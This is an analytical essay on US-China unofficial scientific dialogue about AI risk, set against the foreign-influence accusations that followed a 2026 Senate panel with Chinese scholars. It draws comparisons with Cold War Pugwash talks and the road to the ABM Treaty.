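# Can Scientific Dialogue on AI Risk Between Rival States Survive Accusations of Foreign Influence?

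## Scientific dialogue outside government, and who runs it on AI

Scientific dialogue between rival states is a form of unofficial diplomacy in which researchers, former officials and other experts meet, outside any negotiation, to discuss a danger that threatens both countries. American and Soviet scientists did this through much of the Cold War, most famously at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. Since 2019, Americans and Chinese have held similar meetings about artificial intelligence (AI) in national security, and more recently about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Critics in either country can accuse participants of serving the other.

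In the summer of 2026, two such participants spoke together in Geneva at a United Nations conference on AI, security and ethics. R. David Edelman is a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Xiao Qian is the deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They described seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. Edelman said afterwards on a Brookings podcast, *From Geneva* (2026), that the talks rest on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, and that both sides worry about "sleepwalking" into a conflict.

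A hostile observer in Washington could describe that stage as a Chinese institution gaining influence with well-connected Americans, while one in Beijing could see Americans looking for a polite way to slow China down. People on both sides hold such suspicions. Kimmel (2026), a former US diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that some American policymakers regard China itself as the top AI safety risk, and that China may see proposals for an AI deal as a covert attempt to contain its rise. The question is whether a dialogue can continue once someone with power voices such a suspicion in public.

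### Tracks, private capacity and non-attribution

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part and whom they represent. Track one talks are official and take place between governments. Track two talks are unofficial and take place among experts who speak for themselves. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials join the experts in a private capacity. The organization that calls the meeting, invites the participants and sets the agenda is called the convener.

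An official who attends in a private capacity comes without instructions and cannot commit the government to anything. She can try out an idea that her ministry would never put in writing. She still brings what she knows from her job, though, and afterwards she will probably tell her colleagues what she heard. Conveners count on this, since a conversation that never reached a government would change little. Edelman called the benefit to governments "total deniability", because officials can adopt or drop an idea from track two and nobody can say that they proposed it. He compared this with the UN's expert groups on cybersecurity, in which he took part for years and whose conclusions governments were equally free to ignore.

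Non-attribution rules protect individual speakers. Under the best-known version, the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they learn but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. A participant can later write that some Chinese experts fear an accident with a military AI system, but cannot name them. The rule makes people franker, but a participant later accused of having said too much has no transcript to offer in her defense.

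These protections do not reassure everyone. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and asks for online platforms or meetings in third countries. Xiao also says researchers should not have to fear that good-faith technical discussion will make their future travel or academic exchanges harder.

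Governments have a practical reason to tolerate scientific dialogue outside their control. Companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI, while the state holds the power to make policy, a split Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". Edelman similarly said that people in government do not have time for hundred-hour dialogues and fifty-page studies, and rely on outsiders for them.

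### Four things an accusation can run together

The opinion that the United States and China should cooperate on AI safety can reach an American reader in different ways.

Shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, told an interviewer that the two countries should engage in a "race to the top" on safety. This was open foreign influence, which embassies practice routinely. A foreign state was trying to shape opinion in another country through an official everyone knew worked for it.

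In the same month, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also urged the two governments to talk, arguing in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that shared safety practices would serve American interests. MacCarthy teaches at Georgetown University and Schonander is a former State Department diplomat. Even though the ambassador agrees with them, this is ordinary advocacy, in which citizens press their own government for a policy they think is good for their country.

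If a foreign ministry had secretly paid for an article like this, or had threatened the writer's relatives to get it, that would be foreign interference, even if the words were identical. Foreign interference is influence that is covert, deceptive, coercive or corrupt.

Espionage differs from all of these because it seeks protected information, such as the weights of an unreleased model (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a government's negotiating position. A spy need not change anyone's opinion to get it. A dialogue could therefore leak secrets or substantially shift policy without doing both.

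Accusations blur these categories because agreement is the easiest thing to observe. If an American scientist and a Chinese official both want to keep AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, an accuser can quote them side by side to imply that one is directing the other. That inference is weak, since the two would agree anyway if the danger is real and shared. An accuser would need evidence of concealment, pressure or payment to show interference, and evidence that protected information changed hands to show espionage.

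### Who convenes the AI dialogues

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, counts twelve track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. They differ considerably in who attends and how much outsiders can see.

The talks that Edelman and Xiao described in Geneva are among the longest-running dialogues on AI outside government. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have convened former officials and outside experts to discuss AI in national security. The talks have continued through three US administrations. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and has taken part throughout, said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing and that progress then comes in sudden steps. The discussions are closed, but MacCarthy and Schonander credit them with a 2026 Brookings report that sets out a common understanding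 of the AI risks from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal groups. They also say the talks helped lay the groundwork for the first official US–China meeting on AI, a causal claim that needs to be examined separately.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and some governance experts, and focus on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organizes them with partner institutions. Senior researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao give the series its credibility. The group first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England, and each meeting ended with a public statement. In Beijing in March 2024, the signatories proposed red lines for AI development, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare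 jointly for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called on developers to give assurances of safety before deploying powerful systems. In September 2026, Xiao named IDAIS as one of the places where experts were already working through the technical questions that governments had yet to take up.

IDAIS participants sign their statements by name, so readers and accusers can see exactly which Chinese and Western scientists endorsed each sentence. Less is public about the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, so accusers have less to quote against anyone but more to speculate about.

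Concordia AI convenes Chinese and foreign experts, for instance at forums during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and explains Chinese debates to English-speaking readers. Its May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarized what scholars at Tsinghua, Fudan University and a leading foreign-policy think tank had published around the Beijing summit, with a reminder that these views are not government policy. One of the scholars, Cai Cuihong of Fudan, favored exchanges on testing methods and incident reports, but said China would refuse to be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

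In *International AI safety dialogues*, written before the first UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) urged organizers to guard against suspicion by favoring neither the United States nor China, making that neutrality visible to others, and seeking non-partisan funders.

People inside these dialogues tend to be more hopeful than people who have negotiated with Beijing professionally. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from track two or AI safety to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair security holes in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about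 whether governments could manage it. These findings are weak evidence because they come from only thirteen people, most of them one author's contacts.

### The official track, 2024 to 2026

Governments have held talks on AI only intermittently. Trivium China's *Talking about talking about AI safety* (2024) traces the first attempt to the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2023, where the United States and China agreed in principle to talk about AI. They agreed on a meeting when Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited China the following April, and held it in Geneva in May 2024. A senior US official told reporters beforehand that the meeting would focus on how each side defined risk and safety, Eva Dou wrote in *The Washington Post*. Hass later called the meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of its agenda and purpose. The analyst Helen Toner said at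 the time that a test of the talks would be whether they continued, according to *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

After the Geneva meeting, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk for more than two years. They did agree later in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Concordia AI's newsletter treats that agreement as a result of the meeting.

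It resumed with Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, when he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and that talks could begin in four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported China's commerce ministry's announcement on September 24 that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during a round of trade consultations in the United States. It was the first within the trade talks, but the Geneva talks had come earlier. Because the AI dialogue is housed inside trade negotiations, a quarrel over tariffs could disrupt it. Kimmel lists several US–China channels that fell to unrelated crises, including the military and climate talks that China suspended after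 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two governments then announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said it would next meet "in November".

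The incident channel was even less developed. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Even an established line can go unanswered. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over a crisis link during the 2023 spy balloon incident.

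On November 10 Bessent said the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi met on November 19. The next day Bessent named one result on AI, an agreement between the leaders that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no AI system should launch a major military operation by itself. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no exchange on testing. More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge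 of military AI* (2026).

The circumstances were poor. In September, Xiao had advised against imposing new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. *The New York Times* had also reported that US security services suspected a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company or national secrets. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

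## How an accusation of foreign influence is built

On April 29, 2026, two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont chaired a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Two of the four speakers joined by video from China. Six weeks later, another senator cited the event in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate a foreign campaign against American data centers. Neither Chinese speaker had mentioned data centers. The accusers left public texts at almost every stage, so readers can see what each of them added and on what evidence.

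### What the speakers said

The panel was broadcast live and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside two Chinese scholars. Xue Lan studies technology policy at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

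The two North American speakers seemed more alarmed than the two Chinese researchers in the transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Tegmark put the chance that unregulated AI ends civilization well above 20%, and Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments do nothing. Zeng agreed that the danger was serious but rejected Krueger's bleak outlook. He said nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe, and that AI should never control nuclear weapons. Xue called international efforts fragmented and said China's AI rules were built by trial and error, with weaknesses "here and there". He also called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and asked for "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and protocols together.

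Sanders did not press Xue on censorship or on how freely a Chinese safety institute can criticize Chinese companies, so Xue's account of regulation in China went unchallenged. The evening also clearly gave a Chinese university some good publicity. A week later, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, which Xue heads, celebrated a "rare alignment" between the two countries' scholars. It also credited Xue with more specific proposals than he had made that evening, including shared systems for monitoring risk.

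Sanders told the audience about most of the positions that critics would later cite. He introduced Xue as chair of China's national expert committee on AI governance and a senior fellow at Brookings, and Zeng as a member of the same committee and of a UN advisory board. He did not mention that Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet.

### The first attacks

Two days before the panel, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina pointed to Tsinghua's "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", as Fox News reported. He also noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, and objected that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" while it was shutting American companies out. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called Sanders's concerns about AI overstated but respectable, and said Americans should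 not discuss them in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party.

In a post that Domino Theory quotes at length, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president. *The Washington Post* then ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous".

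Sanders answered, in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together. Trump met Xi two weeks later, and Bessent became the administration's main voice on the official AI dialogue that followed.

So far the criticism was mostly of Sanders's judgment. Harrigan and Bessent objected to giving a rival a say in American policy, but neither alleged in their posts that Xue or Zeng was carrying out orders. Fox News, though, had already called the two scholars "officials" and mentioned the panel alongside a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced in March. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed broader rules.

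### From one panel to a campaign

On May 18, three days after Trump's visit ended, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, published Sam Lyman's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Lyman called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" that ran through state media, a network of American nonprofits and foreign billionaires.

Lyman's evidence on state media is the easiest to check. China's state broadcaster CGTN blamed data centers for higher American energy prices in October 2025, and *China Daily* and *Global Times* ran critical pieces the following spring. Lyman notes that the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. The coverage is therefore hypocritical, but it is open foreign influence, since all three outlets publish under their own names.

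The nonprofits receive money from Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold a technology company and now lives in Shanghai. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave six American nonprofits about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. The network includes Tricontinental, a think tank that has attacked US chip controls since 2021, and CodePink, an antiwar group that campaigns against data centers. CodePink's co-founder, Jodie Evans, is married to Singham. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation found that Singham works closely with Chinese state media. Singham says he does not work at the Communist Party's direction, according to The Washington Times (2026).

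Lyman concentrates on two billionaires, Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, the British founder of the Oak Foundation. He says six foreign-linked charities gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups of many kinds. For groups that oppose data centers, his figure is $39 million, given to twelve organizations mainly by Swiss, British and Danish donors. His closest link to the Sanders bill is a Wyss Foundation grant of $1,255,000 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 that signed a letter demanding a national moratorium, and the bill followed 107 days later. The connection to Beijing here is thin, consisting of environmental grants Oak made related to China's Belt and Road infrastructure program.

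Lyman had been Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury, and before that public policy director at Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin and AI infrastructure company. The Bitcoin Policy Institute discloses both jobs at the end of the report, along with its own long-standing support for building more American computing capacity. The report's conclusions may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check how far the documents support them.

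Members of Congress took up the report quickly. On June 4, Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two other Republicans asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers, claiming to have "strong evidence". Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the reports they relied on did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Asked the same day whether China was funding the opposition, Trump said he was not worried: "they do things to us, and we do things to them."

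Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas went further on June 10 and asked for a Justice Department investigation. His letter, which appears in full in his office's *Cotton to DOJ* (2026), cited the Sanders panel, with its "Chinese government affiliates", as part of the problem.

Several claims had hardened on the way from the think tank to the senator:

- Lyman left open whether state media, Singham's groups and the billionaires coordinate with each other. Cotton wrote of a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party".

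- Police in Delhi had alleged in a 2024 charge sheet that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Lyman reports this correctly at first, but his conclusion describes the payments as "judicially identified", though a charge sheet is an accusation by the police and not a court's finding. In Cotton's letter, "various investigations have found" it to be true.

- The $2 billion appears in Cotton's letter without the names or nationalities of the donors. The very next sentence is about Chinese government affiliates on the Sanders panel.

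Cotton also wrote that no group in the network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign principal to register. But federal prosecutors opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's finances that summer for possible wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering, according to *Congress backs Justice Dept. probe into alleged financial crimes of Shanghai-based businessman* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). At the end of June, ADN Cuba reported that prosecutors had announced no charges. On July 21, six House Republicans sent the Justice Department a further request, which again relied on Lyman's report (Representative Gooden's office, 2026). Neither they nor Cotton cited any finding by an American agency that Beijing had arranged the panel or was directing the opposition to data centers. *China 'throwing gasoline on the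 fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that two House committee chairmen were still asking for an investigation in late September, this time by the tax authorities.

### Four claims that need different evidence

An accusation of foreign influence usually contains four separate claims. An accuser who proves one of them has not thereby proved the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What accusers often offer instead |
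|---|---|---|
| **Affiliation:** the person holds a post in a foreign state or party, or takes its money | Appointment records, published biographies, tax filings, grant lists | A shared cause, or a donor who also gives to someone else |
| **Direction:** the state told the person what to do or say | Instructions, payment for particular work, talking points that officials cleared, reports back to them | Agreement with the state's position |
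| **Effect:** the activity changed a decision or public opinion | A change that came afterwards and probably would not have happened otherwise | Money spent, or posts published |
| **Harm:** the change left the country worse off | An account of what the country lost, set against what it gained | The fact that a rival wanted the same thing |

*Affiliation.* The accusers are right about the panelists' affiliations. Xue and Zeng both advise the Chinese government, and Xue holds a title from its cabinet. Listeners therefore had good reason to discount what Xue said about the quality of Chinese regulation. But an American might want to talk to Xue because of those posts, since a Chinese scholar with no access to officials could neither explain policy nor take ideas back to them. A convener who excluded everyone with a state appointment would have few influential Chinese experts left to invite.

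Accusers sometimes get even affiliation wrong. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor who was developing a very large data center in Utah, publicly called a local nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, a "cell" working for China. He claimed there was evidence that it had received millions of dollars from the Communist Party. The group's tax filings showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Some of the people O'Leary named no longer worked there.

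The case against the panel is weakest on *direction*. The Bitcoin Policy Institute relies on the two scholars' record in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote a 2022 article for *China Daily* that used one of Xi's foreign-policy slogans, and *Global Times* has published him several times. Xue told CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Lyman concludes from this that both were "executing Chinese state media's English-language playbook".

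A record like that is consistent with acting under direction, but equally consistent with sincere belief or caution about what a Chinese professor can safely say. Lyman also gets a central fact wrong when he writes that Xue repeated his criticism of export controls "on a US Senate platform" two months after the CGTN interview. The panel took place fourteen months after the interview, and Xue did not mention export controls there.

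Zeng's remarks also fit the theory poorly. He said that the world should stop superintelligence until someone can make it safe, and a halt would bind Chinese companies as much as American ones. Such statements might do Beijing no harm if it means to ignore them, but an accuser who argues this is treating both agreement and apparent disagreement with Beijing's interests as evidence that Beijing directs the speaker, so no statement could clear him. Instructions from a ministry or talking points approved by an official would settle the matter, but Lyman offers neither.

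Singham's groups are a more serious case. They have a common funder, they have worked with Chinese state media, and prosecutors were examining how the money moved. Lyman finds it significant that Tricontinental and a sister outlet published attacks on American technology policy on the same day. But two outlets with the same backer can easily coordinate without taking orders from a government.

### Covert accounts with few readers

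The best public evidence of covert Chinese activity in the data center debate came from OpenAI on the day of Cotton's letter. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably operated from China, that the company had banned.

One group posted about data centers. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and reached ChatGPT through software that hid their location. They asked for short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, and for comic strips about the price of electricity capacity, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting. Their posts on X linked to genuine news stories. The investigators judged that the operators probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level government clients. This finding meets the direction test better than anything in Lyman's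 report, though it doesn't show that the national leadership ordered the campaign.

The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators used the vocabulary of China's police system and described their accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated comments. OpenAI could not establish who employed the operators.

The investigators found no sign that the data center posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. They put the tariff campaign in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation travels, because it stayed on one platform and nobody with a large audience picked it up. OpenAI has an interest in the subject, since it needs data centers and linked accounts had made false claims about it. Its report of small effects is more believable because a finding of large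 ones would have suited it better.

In late August, X announced it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which roughly 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that X named no accounts or operators. This makes the claim harder to assess than OpenAI's, which came with examples and a description of methods. DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* calls the announcement X's first public takedown in years.

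None of this concerned the Sanders panel, but critics soon used it against the panel. Rosen (2026) writes in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, that OpenAI's discovery makes Sanders's decision to host Xue and Zeng "appear even more reprehensible". Rosen concedes that the covert accounts seem to have had little effect and calls the help that Sanders gave Beijing "unwitting". The argument takes proof that anonymous account operators were acting under direction and applies it to people who appeared under their own names and whom no evidence connects to those operators.

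### Effect and harm

The panel took place at the end of April, so it cannot have caused the bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25 or the letter from the 230 groups, which dates from the previous December. The panel's admirers cannot credit it with the Trump–Xi agreement to hold AI talks either, because Sanders himself mentioned on the night of the panel that newspapers had already reported AI safety as a likely summit topic.

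It is harder to rule out that the wider campaign had an effect. In August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, 12 percentage points more than in February and March, according to University of Pennsylvania surveys cited by Axios. Rising electricity bills and plans for very large projects explain that rise more simply than a foreign campaign does, though someone who already suspected a campaign could point to it as evidence. People also turned up in person at local council meetings in both Republican and Democratic areas. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said of the Chinese accounts that "the debate existed already". Michigan Public reported that Darren Linvill, who tracks online influence campaigns at Clemson University, said his team had not found much and that Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

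Linvill did not rule out secret payments to influencers. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that groups connected to Singham's network have helped to block data centers in one or two places. An accusation limited to specific groups in specific towns would be well supported. The claim that foreign influence has swung national opinion is much larger, and the evidence for it is weak.

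The panel leaked nothing, since everyone involved spoke on a public livestream. If it persuaded some viewers that the two countries should develop safety standards together, any harm to them depends on whether that is a good policy, which Americans were already disputing. That in turn depends on whether such standards would work and whether China would keep to them.

The bill is more exposed to the charge because a ban on American construction alone would slow only one side of a competition. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the idea "idiocy" for that reason. Xue and Zeng asked instead for measures that both countries would take. Sanders supports both the ban and the joint measures, so a critic could reasonably argue, without mentioning foreign influence, that his approach has the United States stop first and negotiate later.

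### The nuclear freeze

American officials made a similar accusation in the early 1980s. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In the fall of 1982, voters approved the proposal in most of the states that held a referendum on it. On November 11 of that year, President Ronald Reagan told a press conference that there was "no question" that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement's big demonstrations and keep the movement going. The White House later cited published articles, including one in *Reader's Digest*, as part of the basis for his claim.

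An FBI report that became public in March 1983 gave a narrower account. It described real Soviet efforts to influence the American peace movement, partly through the Communist Party USA and an allied group, the US Peace Council. But the bureau did not believe that the Soviets had gained a dominant role in the movement or directly controlled or manipulated it.

Reagan's accusation was thus partly true, since Moscow was trying to use the movement, and partly unsupported. Some Chinese operators similarly tried to use the anger over data centers. In both cases, many Americans held the opinion for their own reasons. An effort to influence a movement is poor evidence of control over it, because an intelligence service will naturally look for a cause that is already popular.

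The FBI could also judge foreign control in a way that OpenAI and X cannot, because a counterintelligence service can follow people, meetings and money over years, while companies see accounts and posts on their own platforms. The FBI was therefore the right institution for Guthrie and his colleagues to ask for a briefing. Its conclusions on the freeze came about four months after Reagan's remark, and until then the movement's members had no authoritative answer to give.

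### Why the data center dispute drew the panel in

Some criticism of the panel was probably unavoidable, since Harrigan and Bessent objected to Chinese advisers at the Capitol and would presumably have done so even if Sanders had never written a bill about data centers. But the dispute over data centers gave other people reasons to keep the story going, and without the bill it might well have ended with the *Post* editorial.

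Some of these people had a lot of money at stake. Wall Street banks had begun to list political opposition to data centers as a risk to the whole AI sector. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes industry-friendly groups asking Congress to investigate foreign interference, including a coalition that opposes data center regulation. A nonprofit with links to technology executives was paying influencers to promote AI and stoke fear of China, according to reporting that Domino Theory summarizes. Few of these groups would have devoted money or attention to a meeting of scientists about loss of control if they could not present it as part of the campaign against data centers.

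Guests also become associated with their host's other causes. Xue and Zeng said nothing about where Americans should build data centers, but they appeared beside Sanders, who had written a bill to stop their construction and spoke approvingly of opposition to them in his closing remarks. By June, Fox News had described Ocasio-Cortez, who co-sponsored the bill, as a co-organizer of the panel, although reports from the night name only Sanders. The scholars' silence about the bill let critics assume that they supported it. They could hardly correct this impression, because criticizing the bill would have made them foreigners interfering in American legislation.

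Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety. It objects to foreign voices in an American policy fight before then. A convener can meet part of this objection by choosing a host with no related bill before Congress and limiting the agenda to measures that both countries would have to take. This would not have satisfied Harrigan, but it would have given Cotton much less material for a letter about data centers.

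## How talks between scientists reduce danger

A dialogue between scientists reduces danger only when a government, an army or a company acts differently because of it. In the simplest case, this takes four steps: the scientists agree on a technical finding, some of them take it home, officials there listen, and those officials make a decision they would not have made otherwise. Participants can usually vouch for the first two steps because they were there. The last two happen elsewhere, often in secret, so claims about them need more care.

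### From a meeting to a decision

Each side must be able to check the finding for itself. If Chinese researchers must take an American result on trust, they may reasonably wonder whether it is a policy preference presented as science, and Americans will wonder the same about Chinese results. This step fails when the participants cannot share enough detail to convince each other, or when they settle for a statement that everyone already believed.

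The people who take the finding home need standing with their own officials and enough freedom to report accurately what they heard. A researcher whom no minister trusts may learn something from the talks but have no effect on policy. Officials tend to listen when they already have a decision to make, and to set aside an argument that reaches them five years early. Even when they listen, a military service or an industry with money at stake may prevail within the government. If the government does decide as the scientists hoped, it might have done so without the talks.

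Political scientists call networks of experts that can influence policy in this way "epistemic communities", the subject of a 1992 special issue of *International Organization* edited by Peter Haas. Members have an accepted claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and they share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. An accuser could easily describe a policy project shared by Americans and Chinese as foreign influence.

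In the same issue, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the idea of nuclear arms control from American strategists and scientists to the US government and then to the Soviet Union. It stresses how the experts persuaded their own government to negotiate on the basis of their theories. Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who studies track two, gives much of his attention to "transfer", the field's term for the movement of ideas from a meeting to people who can act on them.

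It is hard to measure whether talks between scientists reduce danger. Governments may allow more contact when relations are already improving, for instance, so talks can coincide with good outcomes without causing them. Researchers therefore rely on case studies, usually of famous successes, which are better evidence of what a dialogue can achieve at its best than of what a typical one achieves.

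### Missile defense, 1964 to 1972

In the early 1960s, both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. Many American scientists came to think that these defenses would make both countries less safe. If one side built a nationwide defense, the other's cheapest response would be to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm it, which would speed up the arms race. ABMs would also be better at stopping the missiles an enemy had left after a first strike than at stopping a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

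Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. Their Soviet colleagues were doubtful. Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, and they found it strange to think that a country might be safer without a defense.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, examines how far the Americans changed Soviet minds, drawing mostly on *Unarmed Forces*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The best evidence is that the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with American scientists. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to those meetings. Repeated contact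 mattered a good deal, and much of it took place outside the main conferences, including in a smaller Soviet–American study group that grew out of them.

Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pressed Premier Alexei Kosygin to limit anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs). Kosygin refused because he thought it moral to defend one's own people and wanted to limit offensive weapons instead. But the Soviets were no longer united. At a conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for ABM limits, while a military official in the same delegation argued against them. Political leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December.

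Five years later the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. It allowed each country to defend two sites, its capital and a missile field, and in 1974 the governments cut this to one site each. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) names two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who heard the American case in 1964 and then helped persuade their government.

Evangelista's argument that the scientists made the difference rests largely on access and timing. Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the premier and members of the commission that handled arms control. Soviet leaders also began to use the scientists' reasoning while the scientists were promoting it. Evangelista even counts a KGB agent among the delegates as a possible route to the leadership. But there is very little direct evidence of what any scientist told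 any leader, and historians may never find much because of Soviet secrecy.

Soviet leaders had many other reasons to sign the treaty. Adler lists several, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of missiles with multiple warheads, the wish to lock in equal status with the United States, and the hope of spending the savings on the civilian economy. Their own ABM projects had gone badly, and Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control success of almost any kind. They had also heard the case against missile defense from American officials as well as from scientists, so they may have repeated it in the negotiations just because the Americans liked to hear it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the treaty's success to its supporters' ability to present it as serving disarmament, stability and national advantage at once.

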